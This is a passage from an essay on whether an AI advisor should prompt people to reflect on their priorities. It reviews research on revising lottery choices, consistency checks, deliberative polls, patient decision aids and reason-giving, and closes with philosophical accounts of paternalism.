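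For most of the other rules, the lack of a clear difference is only weak evidence about what people think of them. In the laboratory, the reverse of consistency produced only seven conflicts, and the reverse of branch independence produced eight. The evidence on independence is stronger because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. The online participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse at the same rate.

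Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains much of the pattern. The two rules with a clear effect concern simple choices, while independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance involve mixtures of lotteries. People may not recognize that they have violated one of these three rules, even when told. But Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it. Someone who rejects a rule and someone who doesn't understand it may both leave their choices unchanged, so counting revisions can't distinguish them.

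### People who never accepted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had picked the rule in question. Their results therefore leave out the clearest cases of intentional violation, which are people who declined a rule, broke it and would have stood by those choices. Herweg and colleagues let 237 participants in Bonn revisit all their choices on four of the rules, whether or not anything conflicted. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither.

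Of the 948 pairings of a participant with a rule, 59% involved no violation, 16% were ambiguous, and the remaining quarter were clear violations. About 70% of the clear violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because Herweg and colleagues also counted people who hadn't endorsed the rule at the start. When they left these people out, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, for example from 73% to 43% for transitivity. But this can't explain the whole gap. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants committed only about 70 violations of standard rules they hadn't picked. Even if all of these were intentional, intentional violations would make up only about 37% of the clear cases in their laboratory.

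The two groups of participants also differed before they saw any conflict, since endorsement of the rules averaged only 61% in Bonn. Herweg and colleagues had removed the control rules, whose presence may make the standard rules look better by contrast, and they called the rules "choice assistants". They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but one adds a 42% chance of €9 and the other a 38% chance. The lottery with the 42% chance is better by the dominance rule, but there is a 20% chance that it will pay nothing when the other would have paid €30, so someone who dreads regret might avoid it.

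The display strongly affected how often people broke the dominance rule. When it showed what both lotteries would pay on the same draw, 52% of participants broke the rule at least once. Another 112 people saw only the prizes and their odds, and none broke it. Most clear violations of the other three rules were still intentional with the simpler display, so the way Herweg and colleagues presented the lotteries doesn't explain their main result.

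The 70% figure has its own weakness, because declining a rule meant only that a person preferred to make the choice themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to pick it. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed that answer. Some of these people presumably rejected the rule, but others may have just left their answers unchanged.

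Fatigue may also keep people from revising. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice, so they picked more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. So an official who leaves both the $8.3m and the $15m unchanged at the end of a long session may just be tired.

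### Asking people for their reasons

An advisor can learn more by asking why someone kept or changed an answer. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same choice in several formats, such as a gamble in two stages and a single list of final odds. Those who chose differently in two formats saw both choices together and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. They could then change either choice, both or neither. The experimenters also included pairs of choices that already matched, to see whether the question alone made people change their answers.

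The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs of answers so that they agreed, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. They also revised 72.9% of their intransitive sets of choices. These results don't rule out a wish to please the experimenters, because the text above an inconsistent pair told students that they had chosen different options in the two questions.

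Students who kept different choices mostly said that the situations were different enough to justify them (57%) or that the options were equally good (25%). Those who revised their choices mostly said that they had made a mistake (46%) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38%). Revisions made for this last reason may not be corrections, because the original choices may have matched what the students wanted before the questions helped create new preferences.

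Over the two sessions, students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, but violations of one rule did not fall. Under this rule, having turned down a safe investment earlier should not affect a later choice. Students broke it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues think some of them may really have wanted to break it.

The flood official's reasons would be similarly useful, because they could show whether the $15m was only a guess or a sign that the model lacks a goal.

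### From lotteries to weights

Experiments on lotteries apply only partly to weights. Like the students, the official has two answers, a rule that connects them and a chance to revise, so officials would probably revise their answers sometimes but not always. But the percentage of people who revise varies so much with the rule and the experimental design that no single figure is a good forecast for the flood plan.

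The closest match to a transitivity violation would be an official who ranks deaths above cost, cost above wetland, and wetland above deaths. Most people can see what is wrong with that. The conflict between $8.3m and $15m is harder to see because it takes some arithmetic. It also assumes that the scales are linear and that the scores can be added up, and the official can reasonably reject either assumption. If Bayle and colleagues are right about complexity, the official may also leave the conflict in place without understanding it.

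Conflicts between weights are also a matter of degree, whereas a set of choices either breaks transitivity or doesn't. An official whose answers imply $8.3m and $8.5m has a conflict that hardly matters, since Plan C ranks first at both prices if cost and wetland keep their ratio. The stakes differ too, because the students were choosing for themselves, with small sums or imaginary pensions, while the official is spending public money and may have to explain any revision to the council.

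### A direct test on weights

*Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?* (Aubert, Schmid and Lienert, 2024) tested consistency checks on the weights people give their goals. Its 769 respondents, from German-speaking Switzerland, weighted ten goals for a choice between six wastewater systems. People who already knew a lot about wastewater could not take part. The survey came in four versions, with or without the checks and with or without a game in which the respondent ran for mayor.

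All respondents set weights by swing weighting. Those given checks also answered trade-off questions, saw the two sets of weights side by side and could change their answers. They could also compare the ranking of systems implied by their weights with a ranking they had given earlier, and they saw how well each system performed on each goal. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a conflict from the effects of the extra questions, information and time. The median time was 42 minutes for the plain survey without checks and 65 minutes for the game with them.

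Checks had a small effect on learning, raising the gain on a ten-point test about the wastewater goals by 0.39 points. But respondents with checks felt they had learned less, and they reported more mental effort. A test of whether respondents could recognize their own preferences showed no clear benefit from checks, although Aubert and colleagues consider that test too short.

Confidence in the stated preferences averaged 3.14 out of 5 with checks and 3.29 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Lower confidence may be justified, because people who discover how hard a trade-off is have good reason to be less sure. One respondent wrote that it was "like having to choose between eating or drinking".

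Many people never finished the survey. The share lost in the table also includes a few respondents whom the researchers removed for careless answers. Weights count as nearly equal if the highest and lowest differed by less than 0.05.

| Version | Started | Final sample | Lost | Nearly equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 375 | 211 | 44% | 2 (0.9%) |
| Plain, with checks | 459 | 201 | 56% | 14 (7.0%) |
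| Game, no checks | 411 | 186 | 55% | 0 (0%) |
| Game, with checks | 849 | 171 | 80% | 20 (11.7%) |

A server failure blocked access while Aubert and colleagues were collecting data for the game versions, so the plain versions give the fairer comparison of completion rates. Of the people who started a plain version, 64.5% finished when it had no checks and 51.4% finished when it did. The groups who finished were similar in age, gender and education. But the people who stayed through the checks may have been more patient or more interested in wastewater, and that alone could explain a gain of 0.39 points.

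Across all versions, 9.1% of respondents with checks had nearly equal weights, compared with 0.5% of those without. The server failure can't fully explain this difference, because the plain versions show the same pattern. However, in Aubert and colleagues' regression, neither checks, the game nor their combination predicted suspicious weights well. This may be because the game without checks had no such cases, and common regression methods give very imprecise estimates when one group has none.

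The raw difference is large, but its cause is unclear. Some respondents may have decided that the goals mattered equally. Others may have been tired, or found that equal weights were the easiest way to make their two sets of answers agree. Aubert and colleagues still recommend checks, but simpler ones that take less effort.

### Consistency without improvement

The flood official could also avoid the conflict by weighting deaths, cost and wetland equally. Equal weights imply a price of $5m per averted death, which is lower than both the $8.3m and the $15m. Plan C would then score 0.70, Plan B 0.53 and Plan A 0.33, but the recommendation would depend on a price that the official had never considered.

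Some people revise good choices to fit a bad rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck designed control rules to be unappealing, yet participants who had picked one changed their lottery choices to fit it in 20% of the cases where the two conflicted. An advisor that counted every revision as progress would count these changes too.

The people who revise their choices to fit a rule don't seem to be the most reflective. In the online experiment on independence, participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. People who changed their choices to fit the rule also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these are only correlations, and that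 a quick answer can reflect a strong preference. But some participants may have let the rule decide for them. One wrote that the inconsistent choices had been the most troubling to make, and that they had switched them all to match the rule.

Revised answers that last would be better evidence of improvement. Students who only wanted to remove contradictions could have made consistent choices within each of Benjamin and colleagues' two sessions but changed them between sessions. The students' original choices matched across the sessions in 68.1% of cases, and their revised choices in 72.2%. This increase is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, so revision did bring the students somewhat closer to stable preferences.

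## What deliberative polling and medical decision aids show about reflection

The people in those revision experiments reconsidered their answers alone, with little information beyond the answers themselves. Political scientists have tested a much fuller kind of reflection, the *deliberative poll*, developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University. A random sample of the public answers a survey, spends a few days learning about the issues and discussing them, and then answers the same survey again. Medical researchers have tested decision aids, which are closer to an AI advisor. These are booklets and websites that help patients work out what matters to them before choosing a treatment.

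### How a deliberative poll works

America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, is among the best-documented deliberative polls. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it worked:

1. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters from across the country, and a control group of 844.
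2. Before seeing any material, the participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").
3. They received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it for balance.
4. The organizers assigned them at random to groups of about 13. Trained moderators made sure that each group covered both sides, without hinting at their own views.
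5. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
6. At the end, the participants rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. They never voted as a group or tried to reach a consensus.
7. The control group answered essentially the same questions at about the same times, but had no briefing and no organized discussions.

Without the control group, nobody could tell how much of the change came from the event, because news and the survey itself can also change opinions over the same weeks. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online polls whose control groups only answered the survey twice. Those groups' opinions still generally moved closer together. If an advisor asks the flood official for weights on Monday and again on Friday, the weights may therefore change even if nothing the advisor said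 in between had any effect.

### How much opinions change

The changes can be large. The table includes results from America in One Room and from a June 2025 poll of Pennsylvania voters, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) summarizes. DACA protects people from deportation if they were brought to the United States illegally as children.

| Proposal | Who | Support before | Support after |
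|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees (2019) | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Continue DACA (2019) | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Give Taiwan military support if China invades (2025) | All | 35% | 69% |
| More visas for low-skilled workers (2025) | All | 25% | 50% |
| Free tuition at public colleges (2025) | All | 60% | 46% |
| Grants to community land trusts for housing (2025) | All | 66% | 44% |
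| Raise defense spending by 5% a year (2025) | All | 44% | 29% |

In 2019, Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals, and the gap between their average ratings narrowed significantly on 20 of them. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew from 4.6 to 5.0 points, though that could be chance. The people with the most extreme views moved a long way. Republicans who had given 10 out of 10 to admitting fewer refugees averaged 6.5 afterwards. Some of that drop was inevitable, since a person who starts at 10 can only move down, but the average for all Republicans also fell, from 7.05 to 4.72, while the control group hardly changed.

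The Pennsylvania results are weaker evidence, because only 175 people deliberated and the lab's summary omits the control group's 502 responses. They illustrate how people react when they learn about a goal's drawbacks. Support for free tuition fell as participants discussed university budgets and the financial aid that many poorer students already get. Support for capping tuition, a cheaper way to pursue the same goal, fell only from 81% to 77%. The flood official might likewise give wetland less weight after learning how few deaths the greenest plan prevents.

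But participants in a deliberative poll of this kind give their views on each proposal separately, so they don't have to trade one goal against another. In Pennsylvania, 69% ended up willing to defend Taiwan and only 29% wanted to raise defense spending, so at least 40% supported the first without the second. They may have thought, as some participants argued, that American forces were already strong enough, which an advisor using trade-off questions would have asked about.

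Most of the change in policy views from the 2019 weekend didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarized questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend and was back up to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, where participants had moved to the right, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. The long-term effect on the overall score, relative to the control group, seems to have vanished, although the participants' voting still differed from the control group's a year later.

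Fishkin and his coauthors reply that a public consultation only needs to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that their views naturally drift back once they return to their usual friends and news sources. This is a fair defense of a poll, but it works less well for an advisor, because the city will live with its flood plan for decades. If the official raises the weight on deaths after an hour of discussion and lowers it again by spring, it's hard to say which weight the plan should have followed.

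### More orderly preferences across a group

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues found that deliberation makes preferences more orderly across a group. This does not directly answer the question of whether it makes an individual's preferences more consistent.

Suppose three council members rank the flood plans. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no plan wins a majority against both of the others. This is called Condorcet's paradox.

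The circle can't arise if the members' preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the plans can be arranged along a line so that every member has a favorite and likes the other plans less the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from the most protective plan to the cheapest, A–B–C. The first two members fit that line, but the third doesn't, because that member likes both ends better than the middle. List and colleagues measure how close a group comes to this pattern by finding the line that fits the most people:

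S = m / n

Here n is the size of the group and m is the number of people whose rankings fit that line. The three council members score 2/3, the lowest possible score for three options if nobody ranks two of them equally.

Across 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, S rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should meet its need for electricity, and not at all on well-known ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. It also rose more among participants who finished with more factual knowledge (0.15, against 0.05 for the others), which suggests that learning contributed. People didn't simply come to agree, since agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues. They seem to have reached a better shared understanding of what they disagreed about, for example that wind power is clean but expensive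 and coal is cheap but dirty.

None of this shows that deliberation makes individuals more consistent. Each of the three council members has a consistent ranking, and the circle appears only when their votes are combined. The measure is useless for a single person because any ranking without ties fits a line that lists the options from best to worst.

In an even clearer example, every member of a large council scores the plans from the flood table, each with different weights. Plan A beats Plan B only if the weight on deaths is above 5/9, and Plan C can beat Plan B only if it is below 5/9. So B never comes last, every member's ranking fits the line A–B–C, and S equals 1. S would still equal 1 if half the members had ignored the ranges when they set their weights, or had given deaths a weight of 0.98 by mistake. The rankings fit the line because the members share a table, whether or not their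 weights express their values.

### Three criticisms and the evidence on them

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes groups more extreme. If most members lean one way, they hear mostly arguments for that side and adjust their views to fit in. Sunstein (2000) adds that people become reluctant to mention facts that contradict the emerging consensus. Deliberative polls try to prevent this through random groups, balanced briefings and confidential questionnaires. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, checked for this effect in 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or regular movement towards extremes, and if anything a faint movement towards the middle.

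That result applies to carefully designed discussions. A review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that polarization increased about as often as it decreased. A principal talking to one chatbot that tends to agree is closer to the situation Sunstein describes than to the deliberative poll in Dallas.

Goyal and colleagues also asked a different question, which is whether people change places. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of participants and asks whether the one who was more favorable before is still more favorable afterwards. Ignoring ties, it is

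τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C counts the pairs that kept their order and D the pairs that reversed it. If everyone moves two points towards the experts' view, τ stays at 1. In the two online polls, τ was lower among deliberators than in the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions. So people weren't all drifting together, as they might under simple social pressure. But τ also falls if people answer more erratically after four sessions on an unfamiliar topic, so a low value doesn't prove that they thought harder.

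Another worry is that confident, educated or wealthy speakers pull everyone else towards their views. Luskin and colleagues looked for such *domination* by gender, education and income, and again found no strong or regular pattern. Participants' reports are a little less reassuring, since only 80% of those in Pennsylvania said that the members of their group had taken part about equally.

In another online poll, with 617 participants from American colleges, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and so did members who never spoke about it, though slightly less. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views better, but new information made no comparable difference. These results are consistent with good reasons persuading people. However, the study is observational, and speakers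 who give well-developed reasons may also be more confident or better liked.

The third criticism, that the briefing could bias the results, has the weakest reply. Every participant reads the same document, so a slanted one could move the whole sample, and the comparison with the control group would count that movement as an effect of deliberation. Organizers have opposing experts check the text, and Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The briefing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in opinion, but it could still determine which arguments the groups discuss over the weekend. A direct test would give two random halves of a sample briefings by different writers and compare their opinions after deliberation.

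### Software as moderator and mediator

Stanford's online platform has replaced human moderators with software. Goyal and colleagues describe how it runs video discussions for groups of 5 to 12 people. Speakers join a visible queue and get up to 45 seconds each, and the group votes on when to move on. The members then draft and rank questions for the experts. The software controls who speaks and for how long, and it doesn't need to take a position on the issue.

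In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India used the platform to discuss how AI agents should behave. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were open to using them for riskier ones if the user had to approve the final step. They also preferred agents that ask users about their norms to agents that make assumptions, which is some public support for prompting reflection. The lab reports no figures for these findings, and the companies that joined the forum, including Meta and Microsoft, build such agents.

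Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" goes further and writes the text that a group discusses. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements of what the group has in common, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the draft with the best predicted rankings. The members criticize it and receive a revised version. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But members can agree on a well-written statement without each having thought the issue through, and an advisor to one person has no common ground to look for.

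### What one advisor can borrow

The balanced briefing is the easiest part to copy. Before asking whether the 0.5 weight on deaths should change, an advisor can give the official the best case for raising it and the best case for lowering it, at about equal length. It can also help the official draft questions for a hydrologist and an ecologist who disagree. It should be careful about playing both experts itself, because anything it has overlooked would be missing from both sides.

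Measuring priorities before and after reflection also takes little effort. The advisor records the official's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before it presents any arguments, asks again afterwards, and shows the official the difference. With one official there is no control group, so nobody can tell what caused the change. A company whose model advises thousands of officials could find out by presenting the arguments to a random half and only repeating the question to the rest. If the weight on deaths rose only among officials who saw the arguments, the company would know that its "balanced" arguments were moving officials in one direction, and it could look into why.

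Other features of deliberative polling depend on people whom an AI advisor can't supply. The Dallas participants spent four days with about a dozen strangers, some of whom belonged to the other party and would have to live with the policies under discussion. A model can write what a resident of the floodplain might say, but no actual resident is there to correct it.

The official isn't a representative sample either. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, such polls aim to show what the whole public would think under good conditions, but an official who reflects, for however long, still gives only one person's opinion. When a city wants the public's considered priorities, the advisor should suggest asking the public. Electricity companies in Texas did this by commissioning several of the polls that List and colleagues studied, and in three of them participants ranked broad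 goals such as low cost and environmental quality.

Finally, outsiders can scrutinize deliberative polls. The organizers publish the briefing and often broadcast parts of the event, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains, so a critic can find a slanted argument and complain about it. Outsiders can't see a private chat with an AI advisor. A company could publish the standard arguments its model gives on common trade-offs, but not the ones the model writes for a particular official.

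### Decision aids for patients

A *patient decision aid* explains the options for a medical decision, with the likely benefits and harms of each. Many also include a *values clarification exercise*, which asks how much the patient cares about things like living longer, avoiding side effects or keeping a breast. Some exercises are simple rating scales, while others are full value models that score each treatment using the weights the patient gives to these concerns.

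Stacey, Lewis and colleagues reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). Compared with usual care, people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to choose an option that matched their values, based on 21 of the trials. They also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. On 100-point scales of *decisional conflict* (how uncertain patients feel about a choice and why), aids reduced feeling uninformed by about 10 points and feeling unclear about one's values by about 8. They made no clear difference to regret.

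These figures describe whole aids, so the improvement could come entirely from better information. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues isolated the effect of the exercises in *Clarifying Values* (2021), a review of 43 randomized trials. Explicit exercises reduced choices that conflicted with the patient's values by 4 percentage points. They also reduced regret slightly, by 0.20 standard deviations. Exercises based on multi-criteria decision analysis, the family of methods that includes the flood official's value model, matched choices to values better than other kinds did.

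For an advisor, this is the most encouraging evidence so far because the exercises are short, involve one person at a time and focus on that person's own priorities. But the benefits are modest, and the most favorable result depends on how researchers define a match.

### Judging success by values that may have changed

Researchers judge whether a choice matches a patient's values by comparing it with the values the patient stated. If an exercise calculates which treatment best fits those values and shows the patient the result, the patient learns which choice will count as a match. In the official's case, choosing Plan C after seeing that it scores highest on the stated weights would count as a success. If the official instead looked at the 16 extra deaths and chose Plan A, that would count as a failure, even if the stated weights were wrong and Plan A was the right choice.

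The problem gets worse if reflection changes the weights. Suppose the official moves to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16 during the exercise and chooses Plan A, which those weights rank first. Judged by the new weights, the choice is a match. Judged by the old ones, it is the worst of the three plans. At least three different stories fit these facts:

- The official learned what the first weights implied, corrected them, and chose accordingly.
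- The official wanted Plan A from the start and adjusted the weights to justify it.
- The advisor's way of asking pushed both the weights and the choice in the same direction.

A study that measures values only once, after the exercise, will report the same success in each case.

A good trial would measure values beforehand in both groups, with questions that the exercise doesn't use. But reflection is meant to improve those early answers, so using them as the standard assumes that reflection can't improve them. Luskin and colleagues use a standard that is better in theory, a person's *full-consideration* attitudes, which the person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited thought. These attitudes define what improvement would mean, but nobody can observe them, so they can't be used to measure it.

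Less decisional conflict isn't a safe substitute. A patient may feel clear about their values because the exercise oversimplified them. Confidence can also fall as people learn, which may have happened in the Swiss wastewater survey. Regret is an imperfect measure too, because a patient can regret a good decision that turned out badly, and people are good at persuading themselves that they chose well.

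Researchers can measure some outcomes without deciding which values are right. They can test whether people know the relevant facts, can say what the weights they give their priorities imply, and still stand by their choice months later. Standing by a choice is imperfect evidence, because someone who has had an operation has a strong motive to keep approving of it. The evidence would be more convincing if the person also saw their weights from before and after reflection, along with every argument the advisor had used, and still accepted how the change came about.

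### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Asking people to reflect can also do harm. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), one of the best-known studies of this, Wilson and Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, but the average was only 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

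Agreement with experts is a questionable test of taste, so a second experiment is more relevant. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students chose a poster to take home. Some first had to describe why they liked or disliked each one. They were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over an art print, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson argues that people don't have full access to the causes of their feelings. When asked for reasons, they mention what is easy to put into words, such as a joke, and for a while they prefer whatever those reasons favor. Their original feelings return later, after they have already chosen.

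This experiment avoids part of the circularity because the measure of a good choice was how people felt weeks later, not anything they said during the exercise. But the experiment was small, and the choice was trivial.

Later work suggests that the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, again found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how appealing advertisements were, but it made them more accurate when they estimated uncertain facts. The evidence is weak for a bolder claim from the same line of research, that people make complex choices better after being distracted than after thinking. Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested it on 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage for distraction.

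The flood decision is more like the factual task than like choosing a poster. Nobody has an accurate gut feeling about $8.3m per averted death, and the official can't foresee the effects of three plans without working through them. A house buyer choosing between two gardens is much more like Wilson's students, and an advisor that asks "why do you prefer this one?" could talk the buyer out of the house they would have enjoyed.

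Having to give reasons could distort even the official's priorities. Deaths and dollars are easy to argue about, while what people value in a marsh may be hard to put into words. If the advisor asks the official to justify every weight, the official could give wetland less weight just because its value is hard to explain. Wilson's results also make the finding about well-justified statements in deliberative polls somewhat less reassuring, since the views that win in a discussion that rewards reasons may be the ones that are easiest to defend aloud. Swing weighting and case tests carry less of this risk because the official compares and chooses without having to justify the choice.

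## When prompting reflection is paternalistic

A house buyer may not want to explain why she prefers one garden to another, even if explaining would help her choose. An advisor that makes her explain anyway, for her own good, is being paternalistic. A single polite question is less clearly paternalistic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions. Someone treats another person paternalistically if:

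1. what they do, or fail to do, interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the person has not consented to it; and
3. they do it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare, or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good.

Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because paternalists put their own judgment in place of another person's, believing theirs is better. Cholbi defends this "rational will" view, which builds on work by Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016).

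### Five ways to prompt a house buyer

Suppose the houses on the buyer's list have gardens of 0 to 200 square meters and commutes of 20 to 60 minutes each way. She gives the garden twice the weight of the commute. On linear scales, 100 extra square meters are then worth 40 extra minutes each way. The advisor predicts that she will regret a long commute and would prompt her to reconsider for her own sake.

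| What the advisor does | By the three conditions | By the rational will view |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her what her weights imply | Not paternalistic, since it doesn't interfere | Not paternalistic, since she does the judging |
| Asks once whether she agrees, and lets her skip the question | Not paternalistic, since she can ignore it | Not paternalistic, since she does the judging |
| Asks again after she has skipped it | Borderline, since the interference is slight | Paternalistic if the advisor assumes she can't judge how much thought she needs |
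| Holds back its recommendation until she answers | Paternalistic if she has a right to the recommendation | Paternalistic |
| Refuses to advise her | Paternalistic if she has a right to advice | Paternalistic, unless it gives its reasons and she comes to agree |

The two accounts differ most about refusals to help. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, discusses Shiffrin's example of a woman who won't help a friend with a carpentry project because she thinks he depends on others too much. He has no right to her help, so it is hard to see how she interferes with his liberty. Shiffrin still considers a bald refusal paternalistic, because the woman alone has decided what is good for him. The two accounts agree when a buyer pays for advice, because the buyer has a right to it.

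On both accounts, whether the refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. If the buyer has given no weights, the advisor can't score the houses, so asking for weights is no more paternalistic than a tailor asking for measurements.

Asking again is the hardest case to classify, because skipping a question takes only a few seconds. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with someone's decision-making that goes against their will or disregards their preferences. By that definition, repeating the question for the buyer's own good is paternalistic. This seems right if she understood the question and declined to answer. If she skipped it because the wording confused her, or has since changed her weights, the advisor has a good reason to ask again that doesn't depend on thinking it knows better.

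Once an advisor has told the buyer about the 40 minutes, *soft paternalists* have no reason to make her wait for its recommendation. The advisor might defend the delay with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, where nobody speaks his language. Soft paternalists think bystanders may stop him, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him. The bystanders hold him back only because they can't warn him, whereas the advisor can tell the buyer what it knows.

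### Whose good the advisor has in mind

The flood official's case is different because the official's weights mostly affect other people. An advisor that tries to protect residents by repeatedly asking about deaths doesn't meet the third condition, so the questioning isn't paternalistic by the standard definition. It may still be wrong, since the city gave the decision to the official.

Shiffrin's account of paternalism doesn't require concern for the person's own welfare. In another of her examples, a man is asking a question at a talk when an excited colleague interrupts to put it better. She cares about the question rather than his welfare, but she has taken over something that was his to do. By this standard, an advisor that pushes the official towards safer plans can be paternalistic even if it does so only for the residents' sake.

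An advisor may also want to improve the official's reasoning. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is *epistemic paternalism*, or interfering in someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. A compulsory consistency check fits that description quite well, because the advisor has decided that the official's thinking needs work, even though the check may not make the official any happier.

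Cholbi adds that interfering with how a person weighs their options is worse than interfering with how they carry out their own decision, because it takes over more of who they are. He describes a mother, a recovered alcoholic, who doesn't want her adult son to drink. If the son has already decided not to drink and she hides a heavy-drinking friend's invitation to a bar, she interferes only with how he carries out his decision. If she exaggerates the dangers of alcohol, she interferes with how he weighs drinking against other things. In the flood case, secretly changing the official's weights would therefore be worse than secretly removing a plan that scores badly on them.

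All these accounts refer to what the paternalist thinks, but it is unclear whether a language model has any opinion of the buyer's competence. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which we define by a state of mind even though people can be cruel unintentionally. For an AI advisor, it may be more useful to look at the rule it follows. If a company makes its model repeat a question whenever the weights a user gives their priorities look odd, the company has decided that those users don't know their own minds, whether or not the model has any opinion of them.

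### When giving reasons is paternalistic

The philosopher George Tsai thinks that giving reasons can be paternalistic, whereas on the rational will view it is the respectful alternative to paternalism. In his main example, which Galley quotes, a woman named Claire has just been accepted by several law schools and philosophy PhD programs. Her father, Peter, doesn't trust her to think of everything and is sure that she should choose law. Although she has another month to decide, he gives her income statistics, placement data and testimonials that evening, and makes his preference clear.

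Although Peter doesn't lie or threaten, Tsai considers him paternalistic for three reasons that together are enough. He acts out of distrust in Claire's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, he shows her this distrust, and he intrudes before she has had a chance to work through the question herself. An AI advisor could easily do the same. Suppose the council votes in a month and the official has just opened the engineers' table. If the advisor immediately lists eleven reasons to give deaths more weight, it has behaved like Peter, even if every reason is sound.

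Galley replies that each of Tsai's conditions comes in degrees:

- **Distrust.** Nobody tries to persuade a person whose judgment they trust completely, so persuasion always involves a little distrust. Peter would have done little wrong if he had only thought that Claire might have missed an article.
- **Showing it.** Peter could have hedged, and acknowledged that the decision was hers.
- **Intrusion.** Peter wasn't willing to let Claire change his mind. If he had been, he would have treated her as an equal.

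Galley's first two points are convincing, and an advisor can easily act on them by raising one specific conflict instead of eleven general reasons. The reply about intrusion is weaker, because a father who would happily change his mind still intrudes by arriving on the first evening, before Claire has looked anything up. Openness to persuasion is also a poor test of whether a chatbot respects someone, since a chatbot that agrees with everything the official says is open to persuasion but shows the official no respect.

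*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but holds that doing so is wrong when it goes against the person's will. An advisor can act on this view more easily than on Tsai's, because it can ask whether the official wants to hear arguments now, later or not at all. If Tsai is right about the timing, the advisor should also let the official set a first round of weights alone before showing what they imply.

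### When silence is paternalistic

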